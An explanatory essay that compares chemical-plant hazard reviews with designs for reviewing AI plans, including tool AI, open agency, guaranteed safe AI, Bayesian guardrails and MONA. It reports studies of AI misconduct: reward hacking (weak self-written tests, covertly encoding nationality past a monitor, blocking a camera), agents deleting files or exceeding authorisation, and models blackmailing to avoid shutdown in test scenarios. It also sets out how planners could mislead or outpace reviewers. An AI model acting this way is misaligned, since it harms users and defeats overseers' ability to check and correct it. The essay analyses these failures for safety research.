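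The file must also contain the design basis of the relief system. To choose the size of a relief valve, a designer has to imagine the runaway reaction that would make it open and estimate how fast the reactor would produce gas. So a designer who left all thinking about harmful consequences to the reviewers couldn't finish the drawings. Kletz and Leveson both wanted designers to go further and design hazards out.

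The review team then passes the problems it finds back to the designers. The NSW Department of Planning advises teams to concentrate on finding problems and not to spend long solving them. This saves time in the meeting, but an alarm or valve added to fix a problem can create new hazards, and the designer who adds it is the first person who could notice them.

Changes after the study get less outside scrutiny. Under the American rule, an employer must consider the technical basis of a change and its effect on safety and health before making it, unless the change only replaces a part with an equivalent one. But the rule doesn't require a separate team to do this. The bypass pipe at Flixborough was a change of this kind. An AI agent that revises its plan after every result would constantly make such changes, and the rule offers little guidance on which ones would need a second reviewer.

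## The case for letting AI propose and separate reviewers judge the consequences

The simplest separate reviewer is a person who decides whether to act on a computer's advice. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that advanced AI should work this way. He thought the institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, planned for AI that acts on its own and neglected AI that only gives advice.

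Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers possible routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky called this kind of software a "tool", as opposed to an "agent". Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other high-scoring actions. Programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in most modern software, so he expected them to be able to build very advanced AI as a tool too.

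A tool can still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. But Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick its user, because it is instructed to display a calculation, not to bring about a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, disagreed that this design would make a powerful system much easier to build safely.

In this arrangement the user is the reviewer, but the tool does much of the hazard analysis because it predicts the consequences of each option. If someone had asked such a tool for the fastest way to empty ICI's storage tank, it would have recommended the bigger pump. ICI's operators could not have identified the danger themselves, so the user would have learned of it only if the tool's model included the vent and its summary mentioned the vacuum.

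Karnofsky didn't trust one review alone, however thorough. He imagined that the institute had designed an AI with supposedly safe goals, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90% if the institute then released it, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. His proposal seems to depend at least as much on people acting in small steps and checking the results as on their ability to judge a plan in advance.

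### Drexler's open agency model

A person can't examine every option a fast AI system produces. Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed having other AI systems do much of the examining. In his "open agency" model, several generative models propose different plans for a task. Independent critics, which can also be AI systems, compare the plans and help people choose. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan a little at a time, with a budget and a schedule, while monitors check the results and prompt revisions.

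He had large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. These already need many skills and take long enough to allow reviews along the way. He accepted that a single agent may be better for driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions come quickly.

The model also requires planners to put their plans into a form that others can use, since a plan that another system will carry out has to exist outside the planner's internal activity. Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are "good candidates for rejection". The critics don't need to understand how a planner arrived at its proposal, just as a HAZOP team can study a drawing without knowing how the designer thought of it. But a clear explanation can still leave out the important part. For example, Kletz's batch reactor overheated because it followed a rule that was easy to understand, "If any fault occurs,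 hold every control where it is and sound the alarm".

The model describes roles, and very capable systems could fill any or all of them. Drexler warned against reading it as a proposal for planners that know how to get things done and critics that know about harm, writing that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Both need good knowledge of the world, planners to write good plans and critics to predict what those plans would do. One general AI model could even play both parts with different prompts.

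Drexler also calls such an arrangement a role architecture. He argues that adding roles is cheap for AI, since an extra check takes computing time instead of another salary. He expects models to be good enough if they usually do approximately what people want, even if they sometimes make serious mistakes, as long as no single proposal, evaluation or action carries too much risk. Keeping steps small is therefore as important as having critics, because a critic that misses one harm in ten is tolerable when each step risks little, but not when a single step can destroy the factory.

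He calls the critics "independent" without settling whether he means independence in knowledge, incentives or authority.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Critics in an open agency give an opinion on a plan. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wanted approval to come with a proof or a number. Their framework puts three things between an AI's output and the world:

- A world model predicts what would happen as a result of the output.
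- A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier works out whether the output meets the specification according to the world model, and provides a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation.

For a laboratory that makes DNA to order, the specification would rule out sequences that could help someone produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. An AI could propose any sequence, but the laboratory would make it only if the verifier showed that the risk was below a conservative limit.

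The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was built or whether people understand it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. A simple reviewer could therefore check the work of a much more capable planner, even an untrustworthy one.

But the proof covers only what the world model covers. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe according to the model has at least a 0.999 to the power *n* chance of staying safe for *n* steps in the real world. That lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

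Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. These are examples from towards each end of their scales:

| Component | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Formal rules built from parts that people have audited |
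| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Some AI products already use a second language model to check an agent's actions. A checker like this would be near the bottom of all three scales, since nobody can inspect its predictions or its interpretation of the rules, and it gives no guarantee. The formal argument that a simple reviewer can check a highly capable planner doesn't apply to this kind of checker.

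One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require accurate predictions. If the danger is real, they argue, a good enough model must be possible. This reasonably answers the claim that nobody could ever build such a model, but the planner might have one before the reviewer does.

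They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a separate world model at least makes them explicit. They recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong while the AI is running and having a backup system ready to take over, since simply switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would not be safe.

### Refusing an action when a cautious estimate of harm is too high

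Several models of the world often fit the evidence but differ on whether an action is dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how a verifier could handle this. They imagine a committee in which each member has a theory that fits the data, and one unknown member is right. If the committee votes, the correct member may lose. If it always adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the danger, but one wildly implausible theory could block everything.

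Their guardrail is a compromise. It gives every theory a starting probability and updates this with Bayes' rule as observations come in. It then ranks the theories from most to least likely, and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The rule for an action is:

refuse the action if the highest probability of harm under any kept theory is greater than *C*

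Here *C* is the highest risk that the people in charge will accept. Suppose an agent proposes stopping a reactor's cooling water for two minutes to clean a strainer, with α set to 0.1 and *C* to 10%. The numbers are invented:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Kept? | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor heats slowly | 60% | Yes | 1% |
| It heats at a moderate rate | 25% | Yes | 2% |
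| It heats quickly | 10% | Yes | 30% |
| It heats very quickly | 5% | No | 90% |

Averaging over all four theories gives a risk of about 9%, so a reviewer that used the average would allow the action. The guardrail instead uses the 30% from the third row, so it blocks the action.

If the theory in the last row were true, the guardrail would have badly underestimated the risk. Bengio and colleagues proved a limit on how often this can happen. Let δ be the highest chance of an underestimate that people will tolerate. If α is smaller than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. If all four theories started out equally likely and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0125, so the guardrail must also keep the last theory, which raises its estimate of the risk to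 90%.

The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list, with a starting probability above zero. The guardrail also has to calculate each theory's probability correctly, which may take an enormous amount of computation, and somebody has to define harm and arrange for the data to contain information about it. The bound allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, which matters for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. A simpler version of the rule, based on a single theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, assumes independent observations and holds only after enough of them.

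Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose from ten options with unknown average rewards, and the game "exploded" if a reward exceeded a threshold. They meant this to represent cases where something a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 5% tolerance for underestimates would require α below about 0.00005.

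Over 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail with a very low α prevented most explosions by refusing almost everything, so the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely refused and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, and sometimes did worse on both reward and safety. At least in this game, the extra caution that provided the guarantee also made the agent much less useful.

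Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold *C* was 10%. A game lasted up to 25 turns, and if each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 93%. A reviewer that approves actions one at a time therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one that approves a whole plan.

### Where the formal work has gone

Four of the guardrail paper's seven authors list an affiliation with LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Such an AI could supply the estimates the guardrail needs. The paper sets out six open problems, including preventing excessive caution, turning a definition of harm in ordinary language into something the guardrail can calculate with, and making sure the agent hasn't learned to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

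ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, has funded related work since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". It has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed a general-purpose version of this workflow, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

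In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities that the cancelled teams would have worked on now seemed likely to arrive anyway. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, by then the programme director, moved £18 million from that work to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann also wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

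The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is concentrating on cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems now connected over the internet. This is an easier case than most plans, because what a firewall does depends mainly on its code and the data that reaches it. ARIA changed course for reasons other than a gatekeeper failing a test. But verifying a firewall will provide little evidence about whether a verifier could judge a plan whose effects depend on chemistry or on people.

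### MONA and foresight from an overseer

The methods so far check a plan after the planner has produced it. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies a reviewer's judgement earlier, while training the planner. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) designed it to prevent a form of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers would not want).

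In reinforcement learning, developers give an AI rewards and adjust it to earn more of them. Ordinary training encourages actions that maximise:

reward now + expected later rewards

An agent can therefore learn to take a step that looks harmless because it sets up a large reward several steps later. MONA removes the later rewards and encourages actions that maximise:

reward now + the overseer's approval

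The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the long run. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. A strange first step that leads to an exploit gets no extra approval, even if the overseer doesn't know the exploit exists.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings. In one, a small language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests and then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

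In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing English applicants' finances more negatively than those of otherwise identical Welsh applicants. The monitor rarely penalised this. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using it.

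The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original researchers' released data that a neural network with ordinary training did this 91.5% of the time. A network trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

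Like a HAZOP team, the overseer must base approval on prediction rather than on observed outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model went on to make. The hidden signals came back because they improved the copy's decisions.

A perfect overseer is hard to obtain, so Heath replaced it with learned models that estimated whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best model also produced no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from the overseer.

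MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. An overseer who didn't know about the vent on ICI's tank would approve the bigger pump, and the agent would learn to connect it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They also expect some loss of performance, and doubt that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that experts at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, where they think developers can still find and fix most reward hacking. They intend it for future systems whose strategies people can't follow.

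### What separation is supposed to gain

Supporters of separate review expect it to help even when the reviewer predicts consequences no better than the planner. One reason is that the two can have different incentives. A planner rewarded for finishing tasks gains nothing by pointing out a harm that would delay the task, but developers can reward a reviewer for finding such harms. AI developers have more control over incentives than engineering firms do because they can choose directly what the reviewer's training rewards, although they may not get exactly the behaviour they intended.

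Separation also leaves a record, because the planner has to hand over an explicit plan and the reviewer can give explicit reasons for accepting it. In guaranteed safe AI, regulators and the public could dispute the assumptions and the acceptable level of risk before anything happened, as they can in other safety-critical industries. Dalrymple and colleagues add that groups who don't trust each other could check the same proof. After an accident, investigators could find out whether the plan left out a fact, the reviewer misjudged it, or somebody ignored the reviewer.

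Unlike the designers of a chemical plant, an AI planner need not have a stake in the outcome. Karnofsky's tool gains nothing if its user takes the advice, and the planners in an open agency produce many proposals that nobody uses. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to influence later rewards.

Any agent whose training rewards approval has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human overseer believe that an action will turn out well. This is true whatever the agent gains or loses from the plan's effects. Asking the agent to explain its proposals, as Drexler's model requires, gives the overseer more information, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also make this kind of reward hacking more likely.

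## The case that the planner itself must foresee harm

Kletz promoted HAZOP for much of his career, but he also wanted designers to leave fewer hazards for it to find. He observed in *Inherently Safer Plants* that chemical engineers usually identified the hazards of a design with a method such as HAZOP and then added protective equipment to control them. He preferred inherently safer design, in which designers avoid the hazard by using less of a dangerous material, using it in a milder form, replacing it with a safer one, or removing the equipment or operation that makes it dangerous. Kletz gave a lecture on this approach in 1977 called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to Chemical Engineering Progress (2012).

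One of his examples is the purification of helium. The gas passes over a bed of carbon, which liquid nitrogen cools to −196°C. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen as an impurity, the carbon takes up the oxygen, and the mixture can explode. A HAZOP team could discover this by asking what might be in the gas "as well as" helium, and would probably recommend an oxygen alarm. Silica gel is less efficient than carbon, but it doesn't burn, so a designer who chooses it removes both the explosion hazard and the need for an alarm.

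A HAZOP team could also recommend silica gel, but a HAZOP comes late for such a change. *Using the HAZOP Study and LOPA to Generate Ideas* (2011), a conference paper on HAZOP and LOPA, a method for judging whether a hazard has enough safeguards, notes that fundamental changes are most cost-effective early on and that engineers rarely reconsider them during detailed design. Sloley, in *Use HAZOPs Properly*, thinks a HAZOP should identify things to check and certainly shouldn't make conceptual changes.

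Inherently safer design can also protect people from accidents whose causes nobody predicted. A review of the bypass pipe at Flixborough might have prevented that leak. But as The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* points out, the leak would have done much less harm if the plant had held less flammable liquid. Kletz explained that such plants held so much because only a little of the raw material reacted on each pass, so most of it had to be recycled. A more efficient reaction would have reduced the harm from any leak. A designer could have seen this benefit without predicting how the liquid would escape, as long as they knew it was flammable.

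An AI planner has similar choices. An agent that needs to free up server space could move old files to cheaper storage instead of deleting them. This would preserve the only copy of last year's accounts even if the agent didn't know it was in one of the folders. A reviewer who sees only the proposed deletion can refuse it or insist on a backup, but somebody still has to think of moving the files instead.

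Leveson makes a broader argument against assessing safety after the design is finished. She mainly criticises the safety case, which *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence in favour. In a mailing-list post titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she adds that reviewers have the same confirmation bias as the people who write the argument. She also thinks regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge each safety case.

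MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, an RAF patrol aircraft, in 2006. The inquiry concluded that safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Contractors wrote the Nimrod's safety case after the RAF had been flying the aircraft for more than 30 years, far too late to influence its basic layout. The paper also criticises the oil and gas industry for concentrating on recovery instead of designing safety in from the beginning.

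Leveson, who invented a method of hazard analysis, wants such analysis to guide the design while the designers can still change it. Her argument therefore counts more against a reviewer who only approves or rejects finished plans than against one who questions the planner from the start.

### How much a reviewer can filter out

Simple arithmetic shows how far the result of a review depends on the planner. Let *h* be the share of a planner's plans that are harmful, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* its false alarm rate. The harmful share of the plans that the reviewer accepts is:

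*hm* / (*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*))

The part before the slash is the harmful plans that get through, and the part after it is all the plans that get through. Suppose the reviewer misses 17% of harmful plans and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. These rates are illustrative, and so are the two values of *h* in this table, which follows 10,000 plans from each of two planners:

| | Careful planner (*h* = 1%) | Careless planner (*h* = 20%) |
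|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans proposed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmful plans accepted | 17 | 340 |
| Harmless plans accepted | 9,860 | 7,968 |
| Plans blocked | 123 | 1,692 |
| Harmful share of accepted plans | 0.17% | 4.1% |

The reviewer would have to cut its miss rate from 17% to about 0.7% to get the careless planner's share down to 0.17%. Somebody would also have to replace or abandon the 1,692 blocked plans.

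When harm is rare, halving either *h* or *m* roughly halves the harmful share, so the formula doesn't show that improving the planner is better than improving the reviewer, and developers could work on whichever is easier. The formula also treats the miss rate as fixed, which is doubtful. A careful planner discards plans with obvious dangers, so its remaining harmful plans are probably harder for a reviewer to recognise. If the reviewer missed half of them, the careful planner's harmful share would be 0.5%, which is three times as high as in the table but still far below 4.1%.

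Persistence makes a careless planner more dangerous. Suppose it submits the same harmful plan five times to a reviewer with a 10% miss rate. If the verdicts are independent, the reviewer has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of blocking the plan every time, so the plan has a 41% chance of getting through at least once. A reviewer that always gave the same verdict on the same plan would avoid this. But a planner will often change something after a refusal, and if the reviewer's objections reveal which details to leave out, the chance of approval could be higher than 41%.

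### How agents behave when nobody mentions harm

If agents already took care to avoid side effects, *h* would be low and most of this would matter little. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models as agents operating a desktop computer and found "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of safety, feasibility or context. Of the 90 tasks they wrote, a third seemed harmless until the agent looked at the context, a third were ambiguous, and a third were contradictory or impossible.

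In one task, the user asked the agent to run a script that would tidy a folder containing two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and that script deleted all the files.

On average, the agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of the tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. A language model judged the runs, and its judgments matched those of human judges 93.75% of the time on a sample. The two smallest models carried out only about a fifth of the undesired actions, but Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability.

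More capable agents have not solved the problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer coding agents on 150 tasks, checking whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it caused a particular harm. In one task, the user wanted a script that would add the contents of one file to another, without adding them again if the script ran twice. An agent met this condition by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to change.

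On average, the four agents completed 95.1% of the tasks. They completed only 37.0% without causing the harm and 58.2% while causing it. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks (98.7%) and also caused harm most often while succeeding (72.0%), so a user who checked only for task completion would have rated the most harmful agent highest.

Neither result estimates *h* for ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that brought out the problem. Shayegani and colleagues refined theirs in pilot runs. Chen, Wei and colleagues had two language models reword ordinary tasks until a weaker agent succeeded and caused harm, then kept the 150 that those models rated best. Human annotators accepted 84% of a sample of 25, so some of the tasks are probably flawed.

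The software around a model also affects how often the model oversteps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding tools on 500 harmless requests that each gave the agent a chance to do more than the user had authorised. Depending on the model, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with the three more permissive tools, but in only 0.2% to 4.5% with a tool that asks before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the tools. In a separate comparison with one permissive tool, the rate was zero when the request stated what the agent was allowed to do and 17.1% when it didn't.

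Agents seem to have more information about possible harms than they use. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) asked GPT-4o for the hazards of an app that recommends hiking trails. GPT-4o listed 1,159 hazards, which the researchers merged into 50, including recommending trails during hazardous conditions. The analysis took a few minutes and cost less than $2, although people still had to decide which hazards mattered.

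Prompting can bring out some of this knowledge. When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to pause before each step and consider the context, Claude Opus 4's rate of blind goal-directedness fell from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. But prompting can't supply a missing fact. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that act in a simulated household and imagine the outcomes of their actions before choosing one. It suggests that much of the benefit comes from restating what the agent already knows. For ICI's storage tank, restating might help an agent that had overlooked the size of the vent, but not one that had never learned it.

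An agent can also recognise a danger and go ahead anyway. Shayegani and colleagues describe an agent that called a change to file permissions insecure, suggested a safer setting, and then made the insecure change. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in three mid-sized open-weight models by presenting each scenario in two ways, asking either whether a policy should block an action or which action to take next. Sometimes a model said an action should be blocked but still preferred it when asked what to do next.

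The researchers then altered the models' internal activity in a way that made "block" answers more likely. This affected the choice of action less than 11% as much as an alteration aimed directly at that choice. In these models, at least, better recognition of danger might not produce safer behaviour. This also supports separate review, since a second copy of the same model, with the power to stop an action, could enforce the judgement that the first copy did not act on.

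### Training planners to take care

Developers can also try to train agents to take more care. Anthropic had found that earlier models sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour in the scenarios to about zero, even though a person, not an AI, faced the dilemmas in training.

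Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, even though this material had little to do with the test. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice training worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the right answers.

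Later training could undo these gains. Earlier research on language models found that even harmless training data can weaken the effects of safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) offers more hopeful evidence from simulated tool use.

The blackmail scenarios test whether a model will do something it can see is wrong. Many harmful plans, such as connecting the bigger pump to ICI's tank, come from people who mean well but don't see the problem. Training a planner to care about side effects should make it look for them more often, but it will find only those its world model can predict.

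### The planner's stake in finishing

Supporters of separate review can reply that a planner rewarded for finishing tasks has a reason to underestimate harm, however well informed it is. Some of the agents that Shayegani and colleagues tested justified their actions by citing the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, noted that creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, then tried to do it because the user had asked.

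Human designers have similar incentives, and Kletz thought these had slowed the spread of inherently safer plants. One of his favourite inventions was Higee, a compact rotating machine that could replace tall distillation columns, so that a plant held less hazardous liquid. It could halve the cost of the distillation equipment, but this was a small part of a project's total cost, and managers didn't want to risk a delay over unfamiliar technology. They had good reasons for their choice, but someone without a deadline might have given more weight to safety.

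A safer design can introduce new hazards. Kletz noted that ultraviolet light can cure coatings without flammable solvents but is itself dangerous in the wrong place, and that Higee has more moving parts than the equipment it replaces. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) calls inherently safer design the most robust way to address risk, but says most facilities need other protections too.

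ICI's factory at Villawood, near Sydney, used both approaches in the 1970s. It made a drug for treating parasites in livestock by a 26-step process that started from ethylene imine, which causes cancer in humans. According to IChemE's *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, the company developed a safer three-step route to one of the early ingredients, starting from a different chemical. The project team still carried out a HAZOP on the new plant, meeting two days a week for nine months. The chemist who developed the process was on the team and recalled that the new plant never needed significant changes.

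## The case that review fails when the planner outstrips the reviewers

The other members of the Villawood HAZOP team presumably knew enough chemistry to follow what the chemist told them. According to the third position on AI plans, review depends on this kind of understanding. If a planner is far better than its reviewers, they can't work out what its plans would do, and their approval means little.

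Yudkowsky gave an early version of this argument in 2012, in reply to Karnofsky's proposal for AI that displays plans instead of carrying them out. He didn't rule the proposal out, but he objected that "Just make suggestions" is an English phrase and not a design, and that building such a system would raise most of the same problems as building an AI that acts.

### Four parts nobody had explained

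Karnofsky had sketched his planner as a short program. It turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky picked out four parts that he called "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work:

- The system has to understand what the user wants well enough to score outcomes.
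- It needs a world model to predict what each action would cause.
- It has to search for good plans without examining every possible one.
- It has to explain the chosen plan and its consequences to the user.

Karnofsky's sketch avoided the problem of how to search for plans by having the program try everything, but even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky gave the example of a Rubik's cube. A computer has a perfect world model of the cube because it can predict exactly what any series of turns will do, yet researchers still needed about 30 years to show that 20 moves are always enough. For harder problems, a planner will at best return a good plan that its search found, so the plan's features depend partly on a search method that the user never sees.

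With ICI's storage tank, a gap in the world model or the explanation could leave the user unaware of the danger. The other two parts could also fail, because the system might not account for the user wanting the tank intact afterwards, or its search might miss the option of fitting a larger vent.

### Plans that people have to take on faith

Yudkowsky gave two examples of plans whose reasoning people can't check. In the first, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might advise moving a pawn to avoid losing. The full reason for the move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position the program has scored. In the second, a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can't work out for themselves whether the protein will fold into the right shape.

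Both examples are somewhat weaker than they look, because people can test an answer without following the reasons for it. They can play the pawn move in many games, or make the protein in a laboratory. Since 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold has accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins, and biologists trust it largely because its predictions have matched measurements. But a track record requires many similar questions and mistakes that do little harm, so a planner that proposes a one-off project, such as reorganising a country's power grid, doesn't have one.

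Reviewers could simply reject any plan that they don't understand, as Drexler's model suggests. Yudkowsky expected developers to respond to opaque answers by instructing the system to produce understandable plans, and thought that this would cause new problems. What goes wrong depends on what the developers reward:

| What the system's score depends on | What it may learn to do |
|---|---|
| Whether the user's beliefs turn out to be accurate | Make predictions that come true because the user believes them |
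| Whether the outcome is good by the system's own measure | Give false explanations that lead the user to that outcome |
| Whether the user ends up happy | Persuade the user to take drugs |

Yudkowsky illustrated the first row with a case a commenter had suggested. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes this and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing, and the prediction was accurate. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, and he admitted that he had made little progress in defining precisely what people gain by having to approve an AI's suggestions.

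Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, argued that nearly all the difficulty lies in summarising the plan. A plan from a very capable system might consist of thousands of computer commands, emails and payments, so reviewers would be judging a summary of it. People can't teach the system to summarise such plans by choosing the best of several summaries, because they don't know what the plans would do. They can train it on easier plans and spot-check the rest, but Armstrong considered this a weak safeguard.

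Katja Grace answered part of this in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* (2014), her notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She distinguished two searches a system could run for someone who wants a lot of paperclips. One looks for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if the person followed it. The other looks for the words that would lead to the most paperclips if the system said them. Only the second search favours persuasive words. The first could still return a plan with a harmful side effect that people miss, but it would not favour a plan for hiding the harm.

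This is a good reply if developers can build the first kind of search. Training that rewards a language model for answers people approve of is closer to the second kind, since the score depends on how people react to the words. Rejecting unexplained plans therefore protects people from a planner that can't explain its plans, but not from one that has learned to explain them misleadingly. Repeated attempts also help such a planner, just as they help one that keeps resubmitting a refused plan. If it can try 1,000 misleading explanations on a copy of a reviewer that has a one in 1,000 chance of accepting each, and the verdicts are independent, it has a 63% chance of finding one that works.

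### What a powerful search can return

Bostrom argues that a powerful search looks for anything that meets a stated criterion, and the first solution it finds may do so in a way nobody intended. This can happen without the planner persuading anyone. If people then follow the plan, the result is the same as if the AI had carried it out. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* makes a similar point about today's agents through the story of King Midas, who couldn't list every restriction on his wish in advance.

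Some of Bostrom's evidence comes from experiments in which programs evolved electronic circuits by testing many variations on real hardware. One program had to produce an oscillator without a capacitor, which engineers considered indispensable. It succeeded, but when researchers examined the circuit, they first concluded that it "should not work". They then found that the circuit was using the tracks on its board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers and was amplifying those signals.

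A HAZOP team with a drawing of this oscillator would ask what could cause "no signal" and look at the components. The drawing would give them no reason to think of somebody switching off a computer across the room. The evolutionary program contained no knowledge of radio and had no goal of deceiving anyone, so a planner can outstrip expert reviewers without being intelligent in any general sense.

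Bostrom also expected trouble before there was a plan to review, because a sophisticated system might plan its own search and begin by acquiring more computing power and removing people who might interrupt it. He thought the search methods of 2014 were far too weak for this. But agents now run programs and use websites while they work out what to do, so a reviewer who sees only the finished plan could miss harm the agent has already caused.

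The usual answer to unforeseen side effects is to act in small steps and check the results. This would have worked for the oscillator, since moving it to another room would easily have revealed the problem. Reviewers also need less foresight because they can observe some consequences instead of predicting them. Bostrom himself mentioned previews and staged changes as options for an AI that carries out commands.

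Armstrong objected that the ability to stop a plan affects which plans the system proposes. If a plan involved killing people one after another, the users would stop it after the first few deaths, so the system would not propose it because it would not achieve its goal. A system that takes these reactions into account would instead favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. As with persuasive explanations, this happens only if the system scores plans by the consequences of proposing them, including how people would respond.

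Small steps also have to be reversible, and somebody has to know which ones are. An agent can move old files to cheaper storage, then delete them a month later if nobody misses them. Adding catalyst to Kletz's batch reactor was a small step, but nobody could take the catalyst out. Acting in small steps is probably the best of the replies for everyday work, where most mistakes show up quickly, but it helps much less with a medicine whose side effects take ten years to appear.

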